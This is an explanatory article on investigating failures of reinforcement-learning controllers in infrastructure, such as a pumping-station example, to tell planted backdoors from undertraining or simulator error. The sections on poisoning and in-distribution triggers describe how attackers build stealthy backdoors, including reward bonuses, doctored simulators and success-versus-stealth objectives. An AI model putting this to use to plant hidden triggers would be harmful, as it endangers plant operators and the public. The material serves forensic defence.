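# Telling planted backdoors from natural rare-state failures in learned controllers

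## Background: how a learned controller can come to fail in a rare state

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes measurements from a physical plant and returns control actions, such as which pumps to run, how far to open a valve or when to charge a battery. Engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the function so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

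A learned controller can run well for months and then take a dangerous action in a plant state (the levels, pressures, voltages and valve positions at one moment) that normal operation almost never reaches. This failure may be unintended, or someone with access to the training process may have planted it. Operators watching the event might see no difference, so an investigator has to work out afterwards which happened.

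Infrastructure operators still seem to use few controllers of this kind. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, describes machine learning in the operating layers of a plant mostly as predictive models that flag anomalies or forecast maintenance, though some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks like load balancing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts two live trials in commercial cooling, one on a university campus and one in a mixed-use building. It leaves out Google's better-known data-centre cooling because no public primary source shows that reinforcement learning ran it. Most of the direct evidence on how these controllers fail therefore comes from simulated robots, vehicles and games, and applying it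 to pumps and boilers is inference.

### Training a controller for a pumping station

One example is the simulated town water supply that Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) built as a test bed in *Gym4ReaL*. The state contains the tank levels, the pressures at chosen pipe junctions, an estimate of total demand and the time of day. The action is a choice of which pumps to run, so a station with three pumps has eight possible actions. After each action, EPANET, a hydraulic simulator, computes the new levels and pressures. A reward function then gives the outcome a score, which rises with the share of demand supplied and falls with the risk of a tank overflowing.

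Each pass through this loop produces one transition, a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The training algorithm uses many transitions to adjust the network's parameters to favour actions that bring more reward over the whole run, including reward that arrives hours later. Several parts of this process are random, such as the network's starting parameters, the demand on a simulated day and the exploratory actions. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Runs with the same code but different seeds produce different controllers, which may act the same on every ordinary day but act differently in a rare state. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

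An untrained program usually can't be allowed to experiment on a real plant, so developers train it in a simulator or on records of past operation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the second, "offline" form, in which the algorithm gets a fixed set of transitions, for instance from a chemical plant's history, and cannot collect more. Some projects combine the two. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) used machine learning to build a simulator from a water utility's logs, then trained a pump controller in it. The logs covered 2019 to 2023 and were recorded every 15 minutes across six pump and valve stations.

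### One event, three causes

Suppose a burst main cuts off half the town at two in the morning. Demand drops to almost nothing, the storage tank is nearly full, and the controller switches on every pump. The tank overflows and a second pipe breaks under the pressure. At least three different training histories could have led the controller to switch on the pumps.

The simplest cause is undertraining. Training rarely or never included a full tank with near-zero demand, so few transitions taught the network the right action for that state. The network still returns an action, as it does for any input, but that action results from parameter updates made for other states. If running more pumps increased reward on most simulated nights, the controller may also run more pumps when the tank is full and demand is near zero.

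A log with one row every 15 minutes holds about 35,000 rows a year, and a half-hour emergency that happens once a year contributes two of them. Operators also work to keep the plant away from its limits, so the records are thinnest where a mistake would do the most harm. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of start-up control in process plants, identifies the key difficulty of learning from logs as estimating the value of states and actions that the historical data do not contain. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys theoretical results in which a single coverage coefficient measures how well the training data cover the states that the new policy will visit. When this coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can reliably improve on past operation without further assumptions, however simple the plant.

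Similar failures occur in controllers that nobody attacked. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained controllers for four standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet, and ran each from 100,000 random starting conditions. The four controllers failed 226, 164, 56 and 112 times. The researchers checked that the hardest starting conditions were solvable, so the failures came from the controllers' actions rather than impossible tests. They kept only controllers that failed at least once and fewer than 500 times, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how common such controllers are. The experiment also does not establish that thin coverage caused each failure.

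Simulator error can cause a controller to fail even in a state it may have met thousands of times in training. For example, the relief valve in a simulated network might open at once, while the real valve sticks. Running every pump into a full tank then does little harm in the simulator, so training produces a controller that does it. More training in the same simulator would only reinforce the mistake.

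A factory heating network in Darmstadt showed this kind of gap, though not a rare-state failure. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller whose developers had calibrated their simulator against plant data, to within 6% on electrical energy and 5% on gas over two days. In simulation, the supply temperature deviated from its target by 0.9 K under the learned controller and 1.1 K under the old rule-based control. On the real plant, the deviation was still 1.1 K under rule-based control but rose to 3.5 K under the learned controller. The size of the gap is uncertain because the real trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions. The calibration had already given a hint of a problem, since several parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted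 ranges. This suggests that the parameters were compensating for an error elsewhere in the model, or that some measurements were off.

A simulator can also be accurate during training and become inaccurate later. Lademann and colleagues point out that energy converters lose efficiency and that owners add components, and CISA lists the resulting loss of accuracy, "model drift", among the risks to plants. Simulator error and undertraining are not always easy to separate. Where engineers built the simulator from logs, as at the water utility, its behavior in a state missing from the logs is a guess, and the controller then trains extensively on that guess. A badly weighted reward can cause similar failures even when coverage is good and the physics is accurate, so an investigator should not treat the list of causes as complete.

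### Poisoning and backdoors

The remaining explanation is poisoning, in which somebody deliberately alters the training data, simulator, reward or training code to change what the controller learns. In the pumping example, an insider might edit the reward function so that running every pump earns a bonus whenever the tank is nearly full and demand is close to zero. Ordinary training would then teach the controller to run every pump in that state, and the behaviour would remain in its parameters after the insider restored the original reward file.

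Poisoning does not have to target particular states. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers an attacker who alters stored measurements from an experiment on the plant, so that the controller computed from them destabilises the plant once it is running. Such damage would probably become apparent early. A backdoor is more like a rare-state failure because it is harmful behaviour planted in a model that otherwise performs normally. The trigger is the pattern or condition that activates the backdoor, and the target action is what the attacker wants the controller to do when that happens. A trigger can be a disturbance in a single reading or, as *BehaviorGuard* (2026) notes, a sequence of states over several steps.

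*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses a backdoor attacker's two aims, attack success and stealth, as quantities to minimise. For attack success, the quantity is the error in states with the trigger. If the controller picks from a list of actions, this error is 1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), where π⁺ is the poisoned policy, a⁺ the target action and δ(s) the state s with the trigger added. It is zero when the controller always takes the target action. For stealth, the quantity is |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)| in ordinary states, the difference in expected total reward between the poisoned policy and a clean policy π from the same training algorithm. The attacker also prefers to show the trigger in the smallest share of training states that still works, since a lower share is harder to notice.

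In that formulation the triggered states lie wholly outside the normal ones, as with a sticker on a road sign. An investigator could look for such a foreign pattern in the sensor record of the night in question. That search is not enough for the triggers studied in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024), which are plausible but extremely rare arrangements of ordinary things. In one test a simulated agent had to cross a grid past a wall of lava, and the trigger was a few extra lava squares that lined up with the wall to form a cross. When the cross appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava.

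For a plant, the equivalent would be an unusual but physically possible combination of levels, pressures and demand. An attacker might cause this combination, or it might occur naturally. So a backdoor could still be responsible for a failure even if the state arose naturally and there was no intruder on the night of the failure.

### Why ordinary tests pass all three

An ordinary acceptance test measures a controller's average performance over a sample of typical conditions, which contains few or no rare states. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind report that a simulated humanoid, after 300,000 training episodes, fell over about once in 110,000 further episodes. Their rule of thumb is that it takes at least 1/ε test episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε.

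If each test fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). If p is one in 110,000, there is a 91% chance that 10,000 tests will find no failures. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 330,000 tests, more than the whole of training. One episode of the simulated water network took Salaorni and colleagues 73 seconds to run, so 330,000 episodes would take one machine about nine months.

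That obstacle makes undertraining hard to detect, but luck or persistent testing can overcome it. Simulator error can't be detected by any number of tests in the simulator used for training, because the tests model the valve with the same error. Engineers don't want to test an overflow on the real plant, but only trials there or in an independently built model can reveal the error.

Attackers design backdoored controllers to pass ordinary tests. Vyas and colleagues ran their backdoored agent and a clean one through 1,000 episodes without the trigger, and both succeeded about 95% of the time. A good test record is therefore almost no help in telling the three explanations apart.

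### Mechanism, intent and identity

"Attribution" runs together three questions that call for different evidence: what mechanism produced the harmful action, whether somebody intended it, and who that was.

Suppose the investigator of the burst pipe finds the bonus for running every pump still in an old copy of the reward code, and retraining without it makes the failure disappear. That would largely settle the mechanism but leave open whether anyone intended the failure. An engineer may have added the bonus to test the overflow alarm and forgotten to remove it. Poisoning means deliberate alteration, so the corrupted reward alone does not establish it. Vyas and colleagues likewise write that models trained by outsiders may have defects "whether deliberate or accidental". The mechanism can also be ambiguous, because trigger-like weaknesses arise even in models that nobody poisoned. *Trojans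 in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding from a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers.

Identifying who planted a backdoor is a further step, and there can be many suspects. Training may have taken place at a vendor or on rented computers. Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated an attack, Daze, that requires only a doctored simulator and no access to the reward. Insiders have the easiest route because they start with valid credentials. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of a model by changing code, though few details are public. Even if a change log records an account name, somebody else may have been using the account.

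There appears to be no public account of investigators tracing a field failure in an infrastructure controller to a planted backdoor. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild in AI models generally, and that the programme's detectors had found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. Documented attacks on plants have used cruder methods. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has been reaching conventional programmable controllers in water and energy systems since at least March 2026, using the vendors' own configuration software on devices left exposed to outside connections.

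This record gives only a modest reason to consider accidental explanations first. Few learned controllers are in service, and a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared has caused no failure to report. CISA also warns that errors in models of this kind are hard to diagnose, so an operator could have seen a failure caused by a backdoor and logged it as a malfunction.

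## First steps after the incident: preserving evidence and checking that the controller was at fault

Plant equipment breaks down far more often than it is attacked, and faults and attacks tend to start with the same symptoms. In *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, official guidance from the US standards institute NIST, Salfati and Pease (2022) warn that a plant will wear out its response team with false alarms if it treats every fault as a possible attack, and will miss the early stages of a real attack if it treats every fault as routine. They recommend that maintenance staff start by assuming an ordinary fault but keep the security analysts informed, and that both groups agree on the explanation before anyone closes the case.

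In *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, written with the control-systems engineer Joe Weiss, Eilts and Lynn (2026) observe that operators at water utilities can recognise odd behaviour in the process but have no training in cyberattacks, while security staff don't know what normal behaviour looks like. Investigating a learned controller requires both groups and the people who trained it, who may work for a vendor.

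### Making the plant safe and keeping the evidence

Operators should first make the plant safe. At the pumping station with the burst main, they would stop the pumps, isolate the broken pipe and hand control to the old rule-based program or a person. They should take the learned controller out of command but leave its computer switched on if that is safe. Salfati and Pease warn that even a reset can wipe a workstation's working memory, and that many control devices keep their logs only in memory, where new entries overwrite old ones and a reboot erases the rest. Operators should also suspend automatic updates and scheduled retraining, since either could replace the controller's files.

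The next step is to collect the data that will disappear soonest. Salfati and Pease suggest a general order: processor caches and registers, network data, memory, running processes, temporary files, disks, logs stored on other machines, and finally archives. The order is flexible, so a file on disk comes first if something is about to overwrite it. They also advise collecting remote connection logs early, because intruders often delete or alter them.

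If the controller is a neural network, its memory also holds the weights (the network's parameters) in use that night, which could differ from those in the file on disk. Some networks carry an internal state from one time step to the next, so their actions depend on the past few hours as well as the current readings. If that state is lost, investigators may not be able to recreate the decision exactly.

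Official guidance doesn't settle what else to collect. Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025), in *Everyone Needs AIR*, point out that standards for industrial plants emphasise preserving evidence but do not specify which data to capture. CISA and its partner agencies tell operators to include AI in their incident response plans. For a learned controller, a reasonable list would be:

- the deployed weights and the file that defines the network's structure
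- the constants that scale the inputs, and any limits on the actions
- the versions of the operating system, the machine-learning library and the program that connects the network to the plant
- the controller's own log of inputs and outputs
- the plant's measurement database (the "historian"), its alarms, the operators' logbook and any recordings of the control-room screens
- captured network traffic and the logs of remote connections

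The scaling constants are easy to overlook. Engineers usually convert each measurement x to (x − μ)/σ before the network receives it, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose the tank's mean level was 3.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.9. A level of 4.8 metres becomes 2.0, which the network has learned to treat as very full. If a maintenance script overwrites μ with 4.8, the same level becomes 0, and the controller responds as it would to an average tank. It may pump water into a full tank even though its weights have not changed.

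The historian may store a reading only every few minutes and miss the values the controller acted on in between, so the controller's log and the captured traffic are better evidence. Salfati and Pease note that network delays can leave devices' clocks considerably apart. If the logs aren't synchronised, an investigator can't tell whether the pumps started before or after the pressure fell. It would be sensible to record each clock's error before anyone corrects it.

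The remaining rules come from ordinary forensics. Investigators photograph the screens and the controllers' status lights, work only from copies, and record who handled each item, when and why. They also compute a cryptographic hash of every file as they collect it, so they can show that it has not changed since.

### Comparing the deployed files with the released files

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

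Salfati and Pease advise pulling the program files off a plant's controllers, hashing them and comparing the results with a secure repository that the operator prepared in advance and kept separately. Their advice was meant for the logic of conventional programmable controllers, but the method works for any file, including a neural network's weights. The check should also cover the scaling constants, libraries and configuration files.

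A mismatch means the deployed file differs from the released one, so something changed it after training. The change may be innocent. A technician may have installed an authorised update without recording it, or an engineer may have converted the weights to a lower precision so they would run on a small plant computer. Some file formats include a timestamp, so saving the same weights again changes the hash. A few controllers continue to learn in service, so their weights should differ.

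To find out whether the change mattered, the investigator can load both versions, compare every weight and run each version on the inputs logged during the incident. If only the deployed version switches on every pump, the fault entered after release, and the investigator turns from training to the update records and whoever had access to the plant computer. If both versions switch on every pump, the change does not explain the failure and the training remains suspect.

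A matching hash is strong evidence that nobody altered the stored file after the vendor recorded the reference hash. It doesn't rule out undertraining, simulator error or a backdoor planted in training, because these all happen before that point. The weights in memory could also have differed from those on disk. An intruder who could replace the file might also have replaced a hash stored beside it, which is why Salfati and Pease want hashes kept apart from the data they protect. Someone could also have swapped the file between the end of training and the release, and only the training records can help show whether that happened.

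### Following the signal from the sensor to the pump

Before blaming the controller, an investigator has to compare the actual state of the plant, the readings the controller received, the command it issued and what the equipment did. The first point where two of these disagree is the place to start looking.

If the tank's level sensor had stuck at one-third full, switching on the pumps would have been a reasonable response. *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2019) studies incorrect sensor readings at a floodgate in the Netherlands, where operators can compare the electronic reading with a water-level scale visible from the control room. Another test, from a sensor manufacturer's manual, is to clean the sensor and check whether its readings become correct, which would point to a technical fault. An investigator should photograph the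 sensor and record its readings first. The paper also allows for human error, such as an operator putting the sensor in the wrong place.

Where there is no visible scale, the investigator can check the readings against each other. Over a time Δt, the level in a straight-sided tank of area A should change by

Δh = (Q_in − Q_out) Δt / A,

where Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out. If the pumps deliver 300 cubic metres an hour, the town draws 100 and the tank covers 400 square metres, the level should rise by half a metre an hour. If the logged level stayed flat, at least one of the three readings is wrong, or water was escaping somewhere.

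A working sensor's reading can still be false when it reaches the controller if somebody alters it on the way. To check for this, the investigator compares the sensor's own display or electrical signal with the value in the controller's log and in the captured traffic. Salfati and Pease describe instruments that measure the electrical signals at a controller's ports independently of the network traffic, but the plant must have installed them long before the incident. Eilts and Lynn add that sensors keep no forensic record and that tampering can happen before a reading enters the monitored network. The water balance may then be the only check left, and an attacker who falsified the flow readings to match the level reading would defeat that too.

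A false reading clears the controller only if a sound controller would have taken the same action on it. An attacker might have injected a small error to activate a backdoor. If the sensor in a full tank read "nearly empty", that would explain why all the pumps came on, but an error of two centimetres would not.

The investigator also needs to check what happened after the controller issued its commands. If the controller asked for one pump and three started, the cause lies downstream of the controller. It could be a stuck relay, a command altered on the network, or someone at the pumps' local panel. Each motor's current draw is evidence of which pumps ran and when. The logbook and screen recordings help identify operators' commands. Salfati and Pease give the example of a rise in pressure that could come from operators closing a valve by hand or from malware changing a value in a controller.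 Vendors' remote sessions and automatic safety rules can also override a learned controller, so the investigator needs to check those logs too.

The controller was at fault if the sensor readings were correct, the controller issued the harmful command, and the pumps carried it out. A copy of the network should then return the same command when given the logged inputs. A sensor and the controller can also fail together. For example, a burst main could damage a pressure sensor and also put the plant into a state that was poorly covered in training. Repairing the sensor would then leave the controller's fault in place.

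### First diagnoses that turned out wrong

As far as public accounts show, none of the best-known misdiagnoses in industrial plants involved a learned controller, but they still help in judging how much to trust a first diagnosis.

In 2017 the Triton malware attacked safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These devices shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives two conflicting accounts of the first shutdown, in June. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the attack, said that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, collected logs and diagnostics, blamed a mechanical failure and missed the attack. Schneider said that it had not been on site, and that the plant's owner had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory. Disconnecting the power had cleared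 their memory, so the laboratory could test only the hardware, and it found no fault.

The attackers kept their access for two more months. If Schneider's account is right, the crucial evidence was gone before any specialist saw it. The laboratory result also deserved more attention, because finding no fault in a device that has just failed is a reason to keep looking. In August a second shutdown affected six controllers, and this time the owner suspected an attack. Investigators then found the malware and remote sessions from the office network to the engineering workstations. The plant's antivirus software had already flagged a Windows hacking tool.

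Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, went unrecognised for longer. Eilts and Lynn write that the Iranians blamed the malfunctions on equipment trouble for more than a year, though their account is brief and second-hand. The explanation changed after security researchers found the malware on infected Windows computers in 2010.

Investigators in Illinois made the opposite mistake in 2011. On November 10 the state's terrorism intelligence centre reported that an intruder with a Russian internet address had switched a water utility's control system on and off until a pump burned out. The memo leaked and led to dozens of sensational news stories, according to Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*. The evidence was a log entry, found by a repairman on November 8, that showed a Russian address next to the username of Jim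 Mimlitz, whose company had access to the system. Fox News' *The Russian water pump hack that wasn't* reports that nobody called Mimlitz, who had logged in himself in June while on holiday in Russia.

ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) describes an investigation by the US government's response team for industrial control systems. Its staff went to the utility, interviewed employees, inspected the equipment and analysed the logs with the FBI, and they found no evidence of an intrusion. They published this finding on November 23, a week after first hearing of the case. The log entry was genuine, but it was about five months old and had an innocent explanation. Although ICS-CERT had rejected an attack as the cause, it had still not established why the pump failed.

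The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 is an example of a slower and more careful elimination. That day, Spain's prime minister said the government was not ruling out any hypothesis. By the next day, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had "preliminarily" ruled out a cyberattack, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. Even that was very fast. After a British power failure in 2019, Andy Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory argued in Control Global's *Control system cyber incident hunting* (2019) that nobody can confirm or exclude a cyber cause within a day or even a week.

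Spain's official inquiry into the blackout took 49 days. According to the Government of Spain (2025), more than 75 people worked on the cybersecurity investigation, which examined the grid operator, regional control centres and generating plants. They analysed 133 gigabytes of data, according to Modern Power Systems. The inquiry found security weaknesses but no evidence that an attack had caused the blackout. This finding is limited to the systems and records the inquiry could examine, and the minister presenting the report acknowledged that some data were contradictory or incomplete and that some never arrived. A security researcher writing as Reversemode (2025) analysed telemetry from thousands of solar inverters, supplied by an anonymous source, and noted that the official report left a possible cyber-physical angle under investigation.

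The evidence that the blackout was an accident became much stronger as engineers worked out what had physically happened. The final report of a 49-member panel, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, generator disconnections and other factors. Red Eléctrica (2026) adds that the first of two critical oscillations was "forced", meaning that a piece of equipment was driving it, and that it started at a plant in Badajoz. Red Eléctrica has an interest in where the blame falls, but the inquiry had already linked that oscillation to anomalous behaviour at one installation. Tracing the oscillation to a plant does not by itself explain why the plant behaved that way.

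### Whether intent matters

Chockalingam and colleagues argue that operators need to distinguish attacks from accidents because the repairs are different. Replacing a sensor works if the sensor was broken, but if an attacker was falsifying its readings, the attacker can still get in, and the wrong repair delays recovery. They say that operators often diagnose attacks as technical failures at first, perhaps because failures are much more common or because staff believe nobody would target their plant. They propose a probabilistic model to help operators tell the two apart.

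Weiss takes nearly the opposite view. In 2018 a ski lift in Georgia malfunctioned and injured 12 people, and on the same day researchers found the lift vendor's control systems exposed on the internet. In Control Global's *Malfunction or cyber attack* (2019), Weiss recounts being asked whether it was a malfunction or an attack and replying that it didn't matter. An insurance company objected that it mattered to them. Weiss's best example is a blackout in 2008, when an engineer's actions in a substation cut power to about half of Florida for eight hours. Only the engineer's motive would have distinguished an accident from an attack. In a later 2019 article, Weiss wrote that whether control systems are working as they should is more important than whether an incident was malicious.

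Weiss also cites a private database of incidents, but it adds little to the argument. Outsiders can't check it, and he has presumably changed what he counts, since his total rose from about 1,170 in August 2019 to nearly 20 million in February 2026. His record on individual cases is also mixed. Computerworld reports that news of the supposed Illinois hack came out through his blog.

Weiss writes that intent doesn't matter as long as investigators can identify the malfunction and prevent it from happening again. Chockalingam and colleagues in effect argue that investigators often can't do both when there is an attacker, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

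Weiss seems right that operators should take a learned controller out of command on the first night, whatever caused the failure. The repair is harder. If training neglected the combination of a full tank and almost no demand, adding that state and retraining may be enough. If somebody planted a backdoor through a simulator that the vendor still uses, retraining in it could plant the backdoor again, and correcting the controller's action in one state might leave a second trigger untouched. An accidental error in a shared simulator would also reach the vendor's other customers, so much of the repair depends on how the fault got into the controller rather than on whether someone intended it.

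An attacker can react to the investigation. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes the US allegation that the attacker returned to the company's network several weeks after the second Triton shutdown and broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. Investigators should keep their notes and copies of the evidence off the plant's network until they have excluded an attack.

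## Reproducing the failure and mapping the states in which it occurs

Investigators can run a preserved copy of a learned controller as often as they like, first on the readings it received during the incident and then on new ones. They should do this on an isolated computer so that the copy can't control a real pump. The aim is to find which conditions lead to the harmful action and whether they look more like a gap in training or a planted trigger.

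### Replaying the incident

The investigator starts the replay several hours before the incident and feeds the logged measurements to the copy in their original order, with the original scaling constants and software versions. If the copy commands every pump at two in the morning, as the original did, the failure is reproducible. If it doesn't, the replay differs from what ran that night, and the cause may be rounded readings in the log or missing internal state from the network.

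Some controllers treat the network's outputs as probabilities and sample an action from them. Uesato and colleagues found that their simulated driver failed about half as often when it always took the most likely action than when it sampled, so a replay has to choose actions the same way the plant's controller does. If that controller samples, the investigator can replay the same moment a thousand times and count how often the pumps come on.

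The earlier hours can matter because a backdoor may respond to a series of states, which *BehaviorGuard* calls a sequential trigger. The investigator checks for this by shortening the replayed history a little at a time. If the last reading alone brings the pumps on, the failure doesn't depend on the earlier hours. If the pumps come on only when the replay includes the hour from midnight, the failure depends on something in that hour. That isn't suspicious in itself, since a controller with memory is supposed to use past readings.

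In this kind of replay, the copy's actions don't affect the readings it receives. Investigators also need to connect the copy to a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next, because the visible mistake may follow from an earlier one. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that is already going too fast for braking to prevent a collision. Investigators work back through the log, substituting a safer command at each step until one prevents the overflow. They then need to explain the command the controller originally gave at that step.

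### Finding the conditions that matter

Suppose the pump controller has twelve inputs. The investigator resets one of them, such as demand, to an ordinary value and leaves the other eleven as they were at two o'clock. If the controller now runs one pump instead of three, the low demand was necessary for the failure. Repeating this for each input gives a first list of inputs that may have contributed to the failure.

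The list can be incomplete. If either low demand or high pressure is enough to turn on all the pumps, resetting just one of them changes nothing, so neither makes the list. Twelve inputs, each set to its incident value or its ordinary value, give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The investigator can run a small network on all of them in seconds and pick out the smallest set of incident values that still produces the harmful action. With sixty inputs, testing every combination is impossible. A faster method is to reset the inputs one after another and keep each change that leaves the pumps running. No single condition can be dropped from the set that remains, though a different order might have led to a smaller set. Repeating the exercise with several "ordinary" states is also worthwhile, since a normal noon and a normal midnight could give different answers.

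Suppose only two conditions remain, a level above 4.6 metres and demand below 10 cubic metres an hour. The investigator can map the failure region by running the network on a 100 by 100 grid of level and demand values and marking where the controller starts every pump. This takes 10,000 runs.

Mapping where the tank actually overflows takes a simulation for every point, and a margin is then more informative than a pass or a fail. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the usual measure, called robustness, with a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is

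ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds),

so a run that peaks at 119.6 scores +0.4 and one that peaks at 120.2 scores −0.2. For a tank with a rim at 5 metres, ρ would be 5 minus the highest level. The map then also shows the near misses.

Grids soon become impractical as inputs are added. Lin and colleagues did not map the failures of their humanoid robot because its starting pose has 47 dimensions, and even two values for each would make 2⁴⁷ combinations, about 140 trillion. They mapped failures on three simpler tasks, training controllers for each with three algorithms. Many failures formed solid blocks in the part of the map where the task was hardest, and similar blocks appeared with all three algorithms. Other failures were isolated points well away from the hard states.

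An investigator would therefore expect a block of failures at the plant's most difficult states even if nobody had attacked the controller. An attacker could hide a trigger there because failures in those states are expected. An isolated patch of failures among easy states is more suspicious, but ordinary training produced the scattered points in these maps, so a patch alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

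### Whether the plant can reach the failure region

Rathbun and colleagues require the set of triggered states to be disjoint from the set of normal states, and Vyas and colleagues write that triggers by definition should not occur naturally. These formal definitions of a backdoor seem to offer a simple test, in which a failure is natural if the plant could enter the failure region without interference.

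The test fails when the attacker chooses a trigger from among the states the plant can reach. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) distinguish two kinds of trigger using Ω, the set of observations the environment can produce. A "simple" trigger lies outside Ω. In one example, they multiplied every number in a video game's memory by ten and kept the remainder after division by 255. An "in-distribution" trigger lies inside Ω, such as a ball in a particular place moving at a particular speed. They trained an agent on the kind of lava crossing that Vyas and colleagues later used, and rewarded it for stepping into the lava whenever the lava squares formed a cross. The agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 ordinary episodes and went to the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with the cross. They had added the extra lava squares to the game,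 but their version can show the same cross with the ordinary rewards in force, so the cross lies inside Ω.

The definition excludes such triggers because, in a state that is both normal and triggered, the controller can't meet both of the attacker's aims, which are to take the harmful action and to perform as well as a clean controller. But if the plant spends a share q of its time in triggered states and the harmful action lowers performance by L each time, average performance falls by only about qL, a drop that no acceptance test would detect when q is one in 100,000.

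*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a trigger of this kind, a combination of the speeds and positions of nearby cars, built for a simulated car trained to smooth out traffic jams. The researchers required each speed to be one that real traffic reaches and each gap to be at least a car's length, and they favoured combinations that were hard to distinguish from genuine data. The backdoor lowered the car's total reward in normal traffic by at most 1%. An attacker driving the car in front could set up the trigger, and an innocent driver could presumably do so by accident.

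A reachable failure region fits both a neglected rare state and a carefully chosen trigger. An unreachable region is also ambiguous. It might contain readings that an attacker meant to inject, but any controller probably has bad actions somewhere among physically impossible readings, because training does nothing to make a network behave well on them. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) warn in *RampoNN* that automated testing tools can waste effort on physically unreachable states.

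If the readings from that night were accurate, the plant did reach the incident state, and investigators need to find out how. An old pipe may have burst, or someone may have shut a valve to cause the pressure surge. To find out whether the plant can reach other states in the failure region, they can search the historian for similar states or calculate which states are reachable. Kresse and colleagues describe the calculation. It starts from a box of possible plant states, looks up the controller's action for that box, and computes a larger box certain to contain every state that could follow. It then repeats the process from the new box. If none of the boxes touches the failure region, the plant can't reach it under that controller.

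That conclusion is only as reliable as the model of the plant. If the model leaves out burst mains, the calculation will classify even the state at two in the morning as unreachable. The calculation also can't prove that a failure is reachable, because the boxes are deliberately too big and one may overlap the failure region without containing any reachable state there. No algorithm can determine exactly which states are reachable for every plant, because the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous physics with switching. Kresse and colleagues used a special type of controller that divides the states into finitely many cells and assigns one action to each, and they tested it on cruise control, docking and steering a car. An ordinary neural network is harder to analyse in this way.

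### Whether an irrelevant signal matters

In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, the trigger was an extra number with no physical meaning, appended to the robot's measurements. A plant's controller might have a spare input channel or a maintenance flag that could serve as a trigger. To check, the investigator holds all the physical readings constant and changes only that signal. If the pumps come on, the controller depends on a signal that should make no difference to the water.

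An attacker would have good reason to choose the maintenance flag as a trigger, since ordinary tests may never set it. But the failure has at least two innocent explanations. Operators may have set the flag whenever they flushed the pipes with every pump running, and a network trained on those logs would learn to associate the two. Or the flag may have been zero throughout training. The usual training update for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so a weight on an input that is always zero stays at its random starting value. When somebody first sets the flag to 1, that random value disturbs the network's calculation.

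Plant engineers have to decide which signals are irrelevant. Time of day has no effect on hydraulics, but it helps predict demand. The last decimal place of a pressure reading should never determine how many pumps run.

### Whether the action stays the same

A common type of backdoor makes the controller take one fixed action whenever the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if every component of the controller's action was within 0.2 of the target action. Their poisoned controllers for three simulated robots met this criterion in 92.4%, 94.1% and 98.5% of triggered states, although the robots' positions varied widely.

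In a constant-action test, the investigator collects several thousand varied plant states and measures how much the controller's actions differ across them, first without the suspected condition and then with it imposed on every state. If the actions vary widely without the condition but all become "all pumps on" with it, the condition is overriding everything else the controller learned.

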